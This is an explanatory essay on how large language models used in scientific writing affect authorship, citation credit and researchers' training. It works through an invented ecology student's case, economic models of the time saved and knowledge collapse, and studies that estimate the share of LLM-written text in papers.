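# Credit, authorship and learning when scientists write with large language models: arguments and evidence

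## What authorship, citation and apprenticeship do in science

A scientific paper names its authors, cites the earlier work it builds on and explains how they got from their data to their conclusions. Learning to produce one takes up much of a scientist's training. In the last few years, scientists have begun to share this work with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text that can write, edit, summarise and code on request. Their help can range from fixing the grammar to running the study. Supporters say LLMs save time and make publishing easier for researchers who have to write in a second language. Critics worry about the effects on credit, responsibility and the training of young scientists. These arguments are hard to judge without knowing what authorship, citation and training were meant to do.

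### Authorship

An author's name on a paper does two jobs. It gives the person credit, which counts when universities hire and funders hand out grants, and it tells everyone else whom to hold responsible if the paper turns out to be wrong. In medicine the best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four conditions, and an author has to meet all of them:

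1. making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approving the final version;
4. agreeing to answer for the whole work, which includes seeing to it that someone investigates and resolves any doubt about its accuracy or integrity.

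Because of the "or" in the condition about drafting, ICMJE does not require authors to have written any of the text. A professor who wrote none of the sentences but critiqued and improved the draft can qualify. So, on the face of it, can a researcher who has an LLM write every sentence and then reviews the result carefully. ICMJE lists writing assistance, language editing and proofreading as work that should be acknowledged but does not by itself make someone an author.

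ICMJE tells journals not to accept chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The human authors are responsible for all of it, and they should disclose what they used the tool for. ICMJE bases this rule only on responsibility and does not claim that a chatbot contributes too little. An LLM may well have done work that would have put a human colleague on the author list, but the people on the byline still get the credit. The rule doesn't settle how much of that credit they earned.

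ICMJE expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts of a paper, and to have confidence in their integrity. If a statistician did the analysis, questions about it can go to the statistician. If an LLM did it instead, responsibility falls to the remaining authors, who may have used the LLM because none of them could do the analysis.

### Citation

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1988), in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, distinguished two functions of a citation. The practical one is to lead readers to the source, where they can judge the claim for themselves, find material that the citing author left out, and follow the source's own references.

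For the person cited, a citation is more like a small reward, which Merton called a "pellet of peer recognition". Scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and in return they get recognition from the peers who use them. Merton held that the other external rewards of science, such as money, promotion and better equipment, all derive from that recognition. In the seventeenth century Henry Oldenburg, who edited the *Transactions of the Royal Society*, persuaded secretive scientists to publish by guaranteeing them credit for their discoveries.

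Attribution, meaning the link from a text, idea or result to the people and sources it came from, was never perfect. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where a finding becomes so familiar that nobody cites its origin any more. He did not worry much about this, since in many cases people who know the field can still tell whose idea it is, but other readers lack that knowledge. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section ICMJE added to its recommendations in January 2026, warns that AI tools may take in material from sources without proper attribution. It makes the human user responsible for citing those sources, which the user can do only after noticing that a sentence in the AI tool's output has a source.

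### How researchers learn the work

Students learn to write papers by writing them badly and having someone more experienced explain what went wrong. Explaining is hard because, according to *Ten simple rules for an effective mentor–mentee writing partnership*, senior scientists have often picked up their own skill without noticing and struggle to say why they write as they do. The article advises mentors to explain their edits anyway, because trainees learn far more that way than when the mentor simply fixes the text. It also warns students against clicking "accept all changes". A human supervisor can therefore also prevent students from learning, and many did so before LLMs existed.

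A rough draft also helps the supervisor. *Writing as formation*, a 2026 article on early-career medical authors, argues that an unassisted first draft shows the trainee's own argument, so the supervisor can respond to it. When an LLM has contributed to the draft, that argument is harder to identify because the supervisor cannot see the model's reasoning. The article therefore advises trainees to draft without AI, revise with it, and disclose its use. It offers no measurements to support this advice, though the reasoning seems sound.

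Doctoral students also learn much of their technical work from colleagues in the lab. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students said they learned the techniques for their experiments mainly from postdocs (researchers a few years past the doctorate) or more senior students. The sample is small and comes from two unusual universities, but few people who have worked in a laboratory would be surprised by the result.

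The usual explanation for why a student can't just learn from the methods section is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and contact with experts, and find hard to write down. In a famous study, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Although there was soon a considerable literature on the device, nobody he interviewed had built one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it, or hired someone who had worked there. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

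Part of the trouble was that the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found machining to that precision impossible, but an American team had used lengths of aluminium banister rail for the electrodes with complete success.

Part of the difficulty may have been that the laser was new and nobody understood it yet, so better instructions could have helped. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings and even manufacturers' part numbers, but the laboratory that set out to follow it still began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins went further and argued that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to write down even in principle. His study of twelve laboratories (the seven British ones and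 five in North America, where he did interviews later) can illustrate that claim but can hardly prove it.

### Invisible colleges

That phone call was an example of informal exchange, the unpublished talk among researchers that includes questions to a colleague, comments on a draft and discussion in the lab. In the late 1960s sociologists did not know how much of it there was. In *How Scientists Communicate*, the American sociologist Diana Crane (1989) recalled that they began by asking whether scientists in a research area formed real social groups or simply read each other's work. Crane's 1972 book on the subject was called *Invisible Colleges*, a phrase the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already used for such groups. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* quotes the book's definition: "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research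 area".

Crane (1969) found that a tie to even one highly productive scientist connected less productive scientists to a large network of influence and communication. Crawford (1971), in *Informal communication among scientists in sleep research*, found an informal network that included 73% of the scientists in that field. Information that reached its small core of productive scientists could spread to 95% of the network.

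Crane admitted that the early data were very limited and the model rather speculative, though she thought later studies had mostly borne it out. Collins was harsher, doubting that scientists know where their ideas came from when asked in questionnaires. He cited a physicist's remark that many people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. If that is right, scientists were losing track of whom to credit for ideas they picked up informally long before chatbots existed.

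Danús, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, traced informal ties through the thank-you notes in journal articles instead of a questionnaire. The sample was 129,750 political science articles from 2003 to 2023, according to Reissman's *Want To Succeed in Academia?*, a university's account of the study. The informal network was larger and denser than the network of co-authors. Scholars outside it published less and had less impact, even when the researchers matched them with others of similar seniority, location and institutional prestige. This is an association, and the cause could run the other way, because good work may attract helpful readers. Thank-you notes also record only the help that authors remembered and chose to mention.

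Informal networks leave people out, and their members hold information back. One of Collins's laser builders claimed to have always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A researcher with no well-connected colleague to ask may gain a lot by asking an LLM and loses little.

### Four levels of LLM assistance

How much an LLM affects authorship, citation and apprenticeship depends on what the researcher asks it to do. Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle*, describe uses at every stage of research, from literature searches to systems that run whole projects. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish four levels of use, which real projects mix: polishing the language, drafting from the author's notes, doing the analysis and coding, and carrying out the whole study.

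An invented paper makes the differences easier to see. Marta, a second-year doctoral student in ecology, wants to know whether street lights keep moths away from garden flowers. She has counted moths in 40 gardens over two summers, and in six of them the street lamp broke down for part of the second summer. English is her third language. A postdoc down the corridor has been trapping moths for ten years.

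Suppose first that Marta writes the whole paper and has the LLM only correct the grammar and smooth the sentences. She makes every decision about the science, and the only learning she misses is some practice in writing English. She does have to check that the LLM has not changed her claims, for example from "moths were rarer near lamps" to "lamps drove the moths away". A human language editor could have done the same job, and ICMJE would not have called that editor an author.

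Suppose Marta gives the LLM her results, a page of bullet points and a dozen references, and it drafts the introduction and discussion. The question, the analysis and the choice of what to claim are still hers. But the discussion includes a plausible explanation that was not in her notes, that lamps matter less around the full moon, and she has to find out whether anyone has published it. She gets practice in judging a draft but less in writing one, so she may never have the useful experience of getting stuck on a paragraph and realising that the argument has a gap.

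When Marta uses an LLM for analysis and coding, it writes the script, chooses the statistical model and reports the result. The script drops the six gardens with the broken lamps. If Marta reads the code, she can ask why, try the analysis both ways and decide for herself. If she doesn't, the LLM has made a scientific decision that nobody has noticed. Without the LLM, she would probably have asked the postdoc down the corridor. The postdoc might have told her how quickly moths return when a lamp goes out, and would have heard about her project and ended up in the acknowledgements.

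The most extreme case is an agent, a system in which an LLM plans and carries out a long series of steps by itself. Marta gives it her question and her moth counts. The agent searches the literature, chooses a hypothesis, runs the analysis and writes the paper. Marta makes some comments and decides whether to accept the result. She may gain some skill in supervising agents, but Sadeghi and colleagues warn that researchers new to a field, as Marta is, may not know which questions to ask.

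Marta has a decent case for authorship under ICMJE's conditions, because she conceived the study, counted the moths, and reviewed and approved the draft. Her promise to answer for the work is the weaker part of that case, because when a reader asks about the six gardens, she will have to search the agent's logs, if it kept any.

From drafting onwards, Marta is delegating, because the LLM does a task that she would otherwise have done. If she asked it to criticise a draft she had written herself, that would be LLM assistance but not delegation. Who delegates also matters, because a professor who has written a hundred such scripts gives up much less by handing over the next one than Marta does.

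### Three separate claims

The worry about LLMs in science contains three claims that people tend to treat as one, though any of them could be true without the others.

The claim about attribution is that LLM assistance breaks the link between ideas and the people who had them. Marta's full-moon explanation, printed without a source, would be an example. Evidence for this claim has to come from comparing papers with earlier work and looking at who gets the credit.

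The claim about the trail of reasoning is that other people can no longer reconstruct how the authors reached a conclusion, including the options they tried and rejected. The six missing gardens are the example here. To test this claim, someone has to try to retrace the steps behind a finished paper.

The claim about learning is that researchers who delegate work to a language model miss the practice and conversations that would have made them good at it. One example is the trip down the corridor that Marta never made. The natural way to test the claim is to see what people can later do without the tool.

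Any one of these can easily fail while the others hold. Marta could cite every source correctly and learn nothing. An agent could log each step it took, and so leave a better record than most human notebooks, while Marta could not explain any of it. The professor could lose no skill and still publish a result that depends on an exclusion nobody wrote down. Good evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other two, and some popular statistics don't directly test any of them. The share of papers with LLM-written text measures how common the practice is. A rise in papers per author, which some studies report, would be equally consistent with all three claims being true or all three being false.

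## Arguments and models: how delegated writing could weaken credit and learning

Few people would object if Marta, the doctoral student, used an LLM to correct her commas. The serious arguments are about delegation, where the LLM writes the discussion, picks the statistical model or runs the study. Each argument has replies, and some are good. One reply, that scientists will put the time they save into better work, is specific enough that a group of researchers has built a mathematical model to test it.

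### Writing as thinking

The argument that writing is part of thinking is older than LLMs, and it would count just as much against hiring a very good ghostwriter. It goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers often understand their own work less clearly than they suppose.
2. Putting an argument into sentences forces the vague parts into the open, where the author can see the gaps.
3. A researcher who has an LLM write the sentences skips that step.
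4. Therefore mistakes that writing would have exposed stay in the paper, and the researcher comes away understanding less.

In *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, published in The Transmitter, the science writer Tim Requarth describes a scientist writing the aims page of a grant proposal. The plan seemed clear beforehand, but every attempt to write it down fails, and after an hour the scientist realises that the plan itself has a gap. Requarth also cites decades of research showing that students learn more from writing about material than from only studying it.

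In Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, four groups of scientists argue with one another. Among them, Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argue that scientists form and refine their ideas while they write. They think it is a misunderstanding of science to hope, as some enthusiasts do, that LLMs will relieve scientists of writing so that they can get on with doing science.

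The usual reply is that talking can help in the same way as writing, because the benefit comes from putting an idea into a form that someone can inspect. Requarth mentions the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who worked out much of their research on long walks together. On this view, Marta could let an LLM draft her paper and lose little, provided she had explained the moths to the postdoc down the corridor, or perhaps even to an LLM.

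This seems right about how the benefit arises, but it is less reassuring about what people will do, because the tool that drafts Marta's paper also answers the questions she would otherwise have walked down the corridor to ask.

A more moderate reply is that researchers should delegate the pointless struggle and keep the useful kind, but to do that they have to be able to tell the two apart. Education researchers use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make learning feel harder but work better, and people are poor at recognizing them. In one experiment that Requarth describes, participants learned to identify painters by their style. They did much better when the painters were mixed together than when they studied one painter at a time, yet 78% thought that one at a time had worked as well or better. Postal workers whose training was spread over a longer period did better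 than those who trained in fewer, longer sessions, but liked their training less.

A stuck writer may be tired, short of a word, or without an argument. Requarth holds that all three feel the same at the time, so nobody can tell in advance which struggle is worth having, even with expertise in neuroscience. This claim goes further than the evidence, which comes from people learning about painters and sorting mail. A researcher also doesn't have to make the judgement every time. Marta, for example, could adopt a rule of drafting first and asking the LLM afterwards.

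Requarth's own department voted for a stricter rule, prohibiting AI in thesis proposals and dissertations so that students would do the work themselves at least once. It knew that it could not enforce the ban. Requarth calls this decision a bet, and says that there is no direct evidence about working scientists, only about students. Experiments on learning can answer part of the question, but no one will run a decade-long experiment that assigns established scientists to write or outsource their grant proposals.

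### Fluent text and the feeling of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand something more deeply than they do. These scientists may also think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or think a tool is objective when it has a standpoint built in.

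The argument applies to writing because people take an explanation that is easy to follow as a sign that they have understood it, and LLMs write smoothly whether or not the reasoning is sound. An author who reads an LLM's fluent draft of her paper will therefore tend to overrate both the draft and her understanding of it. Bender, Bergstrom and West add that we can't help making sense of text in a language we know, which makes us bad judges of it. Requarth, who has written professionally for 15 years, admits to accepting a serviceable paragraph from an AI tool and noticing only much later that the thinking behind it had never happened.

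Fluent text written by a person can cause the same problem, as when a student accepts her supervisor's elegant paragraph without understanding it. The usual remedy is to check the text. Eric Schulz and five colleagues, the most optimistic group in Binz and colleagues, describe good work with an LLM as a long process of checking facts and logic, and revising. A more cautious group, led by Marco Marelli, agrees but warns that checking may take up the time the LLM saved.

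Checking deals with false statements, but the illusion of understanding can arise even when every statement is true. Marta's LLM might correctly explain why her analysis should compare gardens and not individual nights. She nods, but at her thesis defence she can't reproduce the explanation. More accurate models will not fix this and could make it worse, because an author who hardly ever catches an error will probably stop looking. Authors can test their understanding in ten minutes by closing the laptop and explaining the analysis to someone. Because the test is so quick, this argument is a good reason to change how people use LLMs but a rather weak reason not to use them.

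### Who can answer for a paper

ICMJE keeps chatbots off the author list because they cannot be responsible for the work. Pennock and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extend this reasoning to systems that can do research independently. They argue that someone has to answer for a paper and an AI system cannot be held morally responsible, so the people who use it must answer for what it did. They give these people three duties: to oversee the agent, to disclose its contribution accurately, and to deal with questions from scientists and the public after publication.

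The argument so far shows only that a human must take responsibility. To conclude that responsibility weakens as delegation grows, we must also accept that people can properly answer only for work they know well enough to explain. An earlier essay by Pennock, *AI and Responsible Authorship*, makes that premise plausible. Pennock describes authorship as less about writing the text than about authorising it as a fair representation of the evidence. A scientist can authorise sentences she did not write, but it is hard to see how she could honestly authorise an analysis she never looked at.

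The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research*, a summary of an essay in the bioethics institute's journal, warns of a "responsibility gap" in which an AI agent's error causes harm and no human is clearly responsible. One could close the gap with a rule, as ICMJE does, that holds authors responsible for everything, whether or not they understood it. Such a rule establishes whom to blame, but a reader who wants to know why six gardens disappeared from Marta's analysis needs an explanation, which a good log of the agent's steps might provide.

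Schulz and colleagues offer a different reply. In their view, a scientist should treat an LLM much like a human colleague, for instance a knowledgeable assistant in the lab. Human assistants also make mistakes, plagiarise and fabricate. Scientists already have rules for coping with that, so they need no new ones for LLMs. (GPT-4 wrote the first draft of this argument from the group's meeting notes.)

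The other three groups reject the comparison. Bender, Bergstrom and West answer that people, unlike tools, can take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them. Marelli's group notes that one can ask a research assistant for reasons, get to know her values and decide how far to trust her. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman argue that holding an AI system accountable would require treating it as a person, which they think would be a mistake however intelligent it became.

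Some of these arguments are now out of date. Much of the scepticism in the 2025 article concerned what LLMs could do, and its introduction reported that even the best models failed to multiply four-digit numbers unaided. The objection about accountability has held up better because it didn't depend on how capable the models were.

Comparing an LLM to a research assistant is useful as advice about checking, since scientists can treat its draft as they would a draft from a bright stranger. The comparison works badly for learning, because a doctoral student who drafts a paper for a professor also becomes a slightly better scientist, whereas an LLM produces only the draft. Replacing a research assistant with an LLM therefore removes a training place, even if the quality of the work stays the same.

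### Editors, ghostwriters and second languages

Scientists have always had help with writing. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists mentors, collaborators, professional editors, translators and journal templates. The list could also include the less respectable traditions of ghostwriting, where the person who writes a paper is not named on it, and honorary authorship, where someone is named as an author despite contributing little or nothing. A defender of LLMs might ask what further harm they could do to bylines that were never accurate.

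Accepted practices such as translation are good precedents for writing with an LLM. A translator doesn't take over an author's ideas, and neither does an LLM used as a translator. Hosseini and co-authors even argue, in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), that authors should be free to decide whether to mention such help. Ghostwriting and honorary authorship offer only weak support, because scientists regard them as abuses, and making them easier would not be an improvement.

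LLMs also differ from human editors. Feng and colleagues point out that LLMs can produce fluent text at scale and can introduce unsupported claims that are hard to detect. A human editor who added a new explanation to Marta's discussion could have told her where it came from. Bender, Bergstrom and West consider an LLM's first draft a breach of the rules against plagiarism because nobody can trace the source of a given sentence. They add that when an LLM writes a literature review, it produces the claims first and then predicts which citations might go with them. Tools that search for papers before writing about them have weakened the objection about citations, but the objection about plagiarism remains because the model can still use something it absorbed in training without citing it.

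The fairness argument is a stronger reply. English dominates scientific publishing, and researchers who learned it late face editing fees, extra work and rejections that have little to do with their science. Marelli's group and Requarth both have reservations about LLMs but count lowering this barrier as a real benefit, and publication records show larger gains in output among non-native speakers. Feng and colleagues caution that the best tools cost money, so researchers at rich institutions may get further ahead, while those who write without an LLM come under pressure to keep up.

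Marta could write her whole argument in her first language and have an LLM translate it into good English. That would remove the unfair barrier, and she would still do all the thinking. Fairness is therefore a very good reason to use LLMs for translation and polishing, but a much weaker reason to let one decide what the discussion should say. The line between these uses isn't perfectly sharp, because part of writing a paper in a foreign language is knowing what English-speaking reviewers expect an introduction to do. Even so, the argument that writing is a way of thinking conflicts with the argument from fairness much less than supporters of each tend to assume.

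### Where the saved time goes

The most attractive reply to all these worries is that an LLM which does the chores will free scientists for harder thinking. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science*, built a model to test this hope. Two of the four authors, Bergstrom and Crockett, are critics who have already appeared above, but the team gave the technology every advantage. The LLMs in the model cost next to nothing and add no errors. (In writing the paper, the team kept AI away from the prose, took suggestions for proof strategies from ChatGPT and Gemini, and had Claude check the proofs.)

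The mathematics comes from the study of how animals forage. A bumblebee on a flower gets less nectar with every second, and it should leave once the flower yields less than the bee could average by moving on. Duede and colleagues treat a scientist's projects like flowers. Each one begins with a discovery phase of length *s*, at the end of which the researcher learns the project's potential value *v* and either drops it or develops it. Development starts with required work, such as making figures and formatting. After that comes as much optional refinement as the researcher likes, such as follow-up experiments, more statistics and better prose. Each extra hour of refinement adds less than the one before. The researcher chooses whatever policy gives the most value per unit of time over a long series of projects:

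average value obtained per project ÷ average time spent per project

The highest achievable rate, written λ, is the opportunity cost of the researcher's time, because an hour spent on this paper is an hour taken from the next. The best policy is to refine each paper until one more hour would add only λ, and to abandon projects below a certain value. LLMs raise λ whichever phase they speed up, but the other effects differ:

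- If they speed up discovery, researchers become choosier about which projects to develop, and develop those less thoroughly.
- If they speed up the required work, researchers become less choosy and publish projects they would once have dropped. Again they refine each paper less.
- If they speed up refinement, researchers develop each paper more thoroughly. They may become more or less choosy, depending on how quickly the returns diminish.

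Duede and colleagues summarize their findings by saying that LLMs will push scientists "to do more, less well". This summary fits their results for discovery and required work but obscures their result for refinement.

An example with invented numbers shows where the result comes from. Suppose a paper needs *s* months of set-up and *r* months of refinement, and is worth √*r*. The researcher wants the highest value per month, √*r* ÷ (*s* + *r*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *s* + *r* = 2*r*, so the best choice is to refine for as long as the set-up took (*r* = *s*). With four months of set-up, each paper takes eight months and is worth 2. If an LLM cuts the set-up to two months, the best refinement time also falls to two months, and each paper is worth √2, or about 1.41. The results over two years, for this and some other cases, are as follows.

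| What happens | Months per paper | Papers in 24 months | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM | 8 | 3 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| Set-up twice as fast | 4 | 6 | 1.41 | 8.5 |
| Set-up twice as fast, but all the saved time goes into refinement | 8 | 3 | 2.45 | 7.3 |
| Refinement twice as fast | 8 | 3 | 2.83 | 8.5 |
| Both twice as fast | 4 | 6 | 2.00 | 12.0 |

With faster set-up alone, the researcher publishes twice as many papers, each worth 29% less, so their total value rises by 41%. In the full model, the researcher's total value per month also rises in every case. "Less well" describes the single paper, so it doesn't follow that science gets worse.

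The economist Joshua Gans made much the same point in Li Huiyu (2026), *Scientists Using Large Language Models Will "Do More, at Lower Quality"*, a Chinese news report on the model. He suggested that less polishing may be a fair trade-off for more results.

The fall in quality also depends on LLMs speeding up set-up and chores more than refinement. If they speed up everything equally, as in the last row, the researcher does the same work in less time, and each paper is exactly as good as before. This also holds in the full model. LLMs that write code can run extra checks on a result about as readily as they can format a bibliography, so it isn't obvious which phase they will speed up most, and this probably varies by field.

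Another assumption is that values add up, so that two papers worth 1.41 each beat one worth 2.45. Hiring committees that count papers encourage researchers to think this way. Bergstrom told Li that LLMs mostly expose an existing fault, and proposed judging tenure candidates by their five best papers. Under that rule, the third row would look much better than the second.

The model also leaves out the work of reading the papers. In the example, the three extra papers together bring in only about 2.5. If the burden on other people of reviewing and reading each paper is more than about 0.83 on the same scale, faster set-up leaves science as a whole worse off. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models the readers' side, with writing taking less effort while readers' attention stays fixed. Readers end up checking papers by authors of middling reputation, trusting the famous and ignoring the unknown.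 That would be hard on newcomers like Marta, whatever the quality of their work. The sociologist James Evans, who edits two journals, told Li that submissions had risen about ninefold and that over 90% of them were AI-generated slop. Two journals are a small sample, but his account suggests that the burden of reading is far from zero.

Duede and colleagues also hold institutions fixed, which they defend as reasonable in the short run. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) drops that assumption and reaches nearly the opposite prediction. When good papers become easier to write, journals raise their standards, and researchers spend the time they saved on longer and more technical papers to keep their place. In both models, scientists end up with no more free time.

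Counting papers wouldn't test these arguments, because a rise in papers per author doesn't show that anyone is taking less care. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) points out that researchers can also lengthen their publication lists by collaborating more.

### What happens to shared knowledge

In the foraging model, a month of refinement improves the paper but not the skills of the person refining it. If Marta learns her trade during those months, she loses more by cutting them than the model shows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) makes learning central to its model. That model covers decision-makers in general, with investors and doctors as the main examples, so it needs some adapting to apply to scientists.

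In this model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how moths respond to light, is useful to everyone and slowly goes out of date as the world changes. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's case, such as what happened in Marta's 40 gardens. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that specific knowledge is worthless without the general kind, just as a list of symptoms is little use to someone who knows no medicine.

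People acquire general knowledge and knowledge of their own case through the same effort. They make that effort to help with their own case, but each also adds a little to the community's general knowledge, for which they aren't rewarded. If an AI agent then gives them accurate advice on their own cases, people sensibly make less effort, and their decisions may well improve at first. But they also contribute less to general knowledge, so the shared stock shrinks. Because general knowledge is what makes effort worthwhile, people then try even less.

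In symbols, let *X* be the precision of general knowledge (the inverse of its variance, so higher is better), *e* each person's effort and *I* the number of people who pool what they learn. Then

1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + *k* × *I* × *e*) + Σ²

where *k* is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields and Σ² is the speed at which the world changes. The accuracy of the AI appears nowhere in the equation. It does its damage entirely by lowering *e*.

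How much AI harms general knowledge depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about 4%. Below that value, general knowledge settles at a single positive level, which falls as AI becomes more accurate but approaches zero only as accuracy grows without limit. Above it, general knowledge can also settle at zero. A society that starts with too little general knowledge ends up there, and more accurate AI raises the amount needed to avoid it. Once AI passes a certain accuracy, the positive level is no longer possible, and general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

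The frightening result thus depends on people cutting their effort very sharply when the reward for it falls slightly. The analysis is purely theoretical and does not show whether scientists behave this way. Acemoglu and colleagues say that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less sensitive to reward. Doctoral requirements presumably do the same, which gives Requarth's department an argument for its ban, even though the ban is unenforceable.

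Even without a collapse, more accurate AI can leave people worse off. Under a mild technical condition, there is a best level of accuracy, beyond which the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who blurs the AI's recommendations. If general knowledge had already run low, the regulator would suppress the recommendations altogether until that knowledge recovered. A gentler remedy is to pool what people learn more effectively. This always helps in the basic model, but the accuracy a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share their knowledge.

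The basic model's assumption that AI produces no general knowledge of its own is already outdated, because AI systems now prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues cover this in an extension, where a steady flow of AI-generated knowledge keeps the stock of general knowledge above zero. More accurate advice still reduces human effort and general knowledge, but a larger flow of AI discoveries raises both. If that flow grew fast enough, total knowledge could increase even as people learned less from their own work. Whether this would count as success depends on what science is for. Botvinick and Gershman argue that basic science aims at human understanding, which accurate predictions from a machine do not provide by themselves.

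In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each period in the model brings a new cohort of identical people, with no older ones to teach them, and argues that adding overlapping generations would change the main results about stability. Generations in a laboratory overlap for years, and much of the knowledge they pass on is tacit. The objection is strong as long as students keep asking older colleagues, but an LLM may make them less inclined to ask.

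The assumption that nobody is rewarded for general knowledge seems the most doubtful one for science. Scientists publish general knowledge for a living, and they receive Merton's pellets of recognition in return. The model therefore fits published findings rather badly, but it fits informal exchange much better, because the postdoc who tells Marta how quickly moths come back after a lamp goes out gets a line in the acknowledgements at most.

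## Measurements of AI-written text in papers, and how much is disclosed

Scientists routinely write with LLMs, so the arguments about delegation matter in practice. By December 2025, about nine in ten open-access biomedical papers contained signs of LLM assistance, though this is weaker evidence of delegation than it looks. Few authors mention that they used an LLM, so researchers rely on detectors, which are statistical methods that estimate whether an LLM wrote or edited a text, or what share of a collection of texts it wrote or edited.

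### Surplus words

LLMs use some words far more often than people do. In early versions of ChatGPT, these included "delve", "underscore" and "intricate". A single "delve" doesn't show that an LLM helped write a paper, because people use the word too, but a sudden rise in its use across a million papers is harder to explain without LLMs.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for such jumps in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. Their method resembles how epidemiologists estimated pandemic deaths, by comparing total deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, and as many as 40% in some groups of papers.

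Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) report in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* that the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from before ChatGPT predicted 33%. The share of abstracts edited with an LLM must be higher than this surplus of 17 percentage points, because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding "these", and many of the abstracts it edited would have contained the word anyway.

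### The mixture estimate

A researcher who also knows how often LLMs use a word can estimate the share itself and not just a minimum. The papers are a mixture of human text and LLM text, so

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × LLM frequency

where α is the share of LLM text. Suppose a word has a frequency of 0.1% in human text, 1.1% in LLM text and 0.4% in the papers under study. Then 0.4 = (1 − α) × 0.1 + α × 1.1, which simplifies to 0.4 = 0.1 + α, so α = 0.3.

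In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues used the frequencies of many words at once to estimate how much text LLMs had modified in 1.1 million papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. They took the word frequencies for human writing from papers written before ChatGPT, and those for LLM writing from text they generated themselves. They estimated that by the end of the period, LLMs had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, compared with 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in a group of *Nature* journals.

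They also tested the method on mixtures of human and LLM text in known proportions, and its estimates were never off by more than 3.5 percentage points. When they applied it to papers from November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the estimated LLM share was still about 2% to 3%. Those are presumably false positives, human sentences that resemble an LLM's.

The weak point is the word's frequency in LLM text, since nobody knows which models and prompts the authors used. If the example word had a frequency of only 0.6% in the LLM text that authors actually pasted in, the same papers would give α = 0.6, twice the earlier estimate. This problem arises in practice. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two teams estimated LLM use in computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18%. The models also keep changing. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found in *Beyond Via* that newer models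 have largely dropped "delve" and "intricate", and that some now put "via" and "beyond" into titles.

### Classifiers for single papers

Surplus-word counts and mixture models estimate how much AI-written text there is across a whole literature. An editor who is suspicious of one manuscript needs a classifier, a program that labels a single document as human or machine text. Some classifiers measure statistical properties, such as how predictable each word is, while others learn from examples of human and machine text.

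False positives do much more harm when a classifier is used to judge individual papers. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of human-written papers. Someone estimating the share of LLM text in 100,000 papers can correct for that. An editor who runs it on 1,000 manuscripts written without an LLM will wrongly suspect 20 authors, with no way to tell which flags are mistakes. The mistakes also fall unevenly. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) review the research on classifiers and note that they produce false positives on non-standard varieties of English and fail after simple edits, and that OpenAI withdrew one because of its low accuracy. Marta, whose third language is English, would have reason to worry about being flagged even if she had written every word herself.

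### Words that stop working

In the spring of 2024, several studies of words that suggest LLM use attracted wide attention. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) reports that authors then abruptly stopped using some of the publicised words, while less famous ones kept spreading. Authors may simply have learned that "delve" was bad style, or they may have been trying to hide their use of LLMs.

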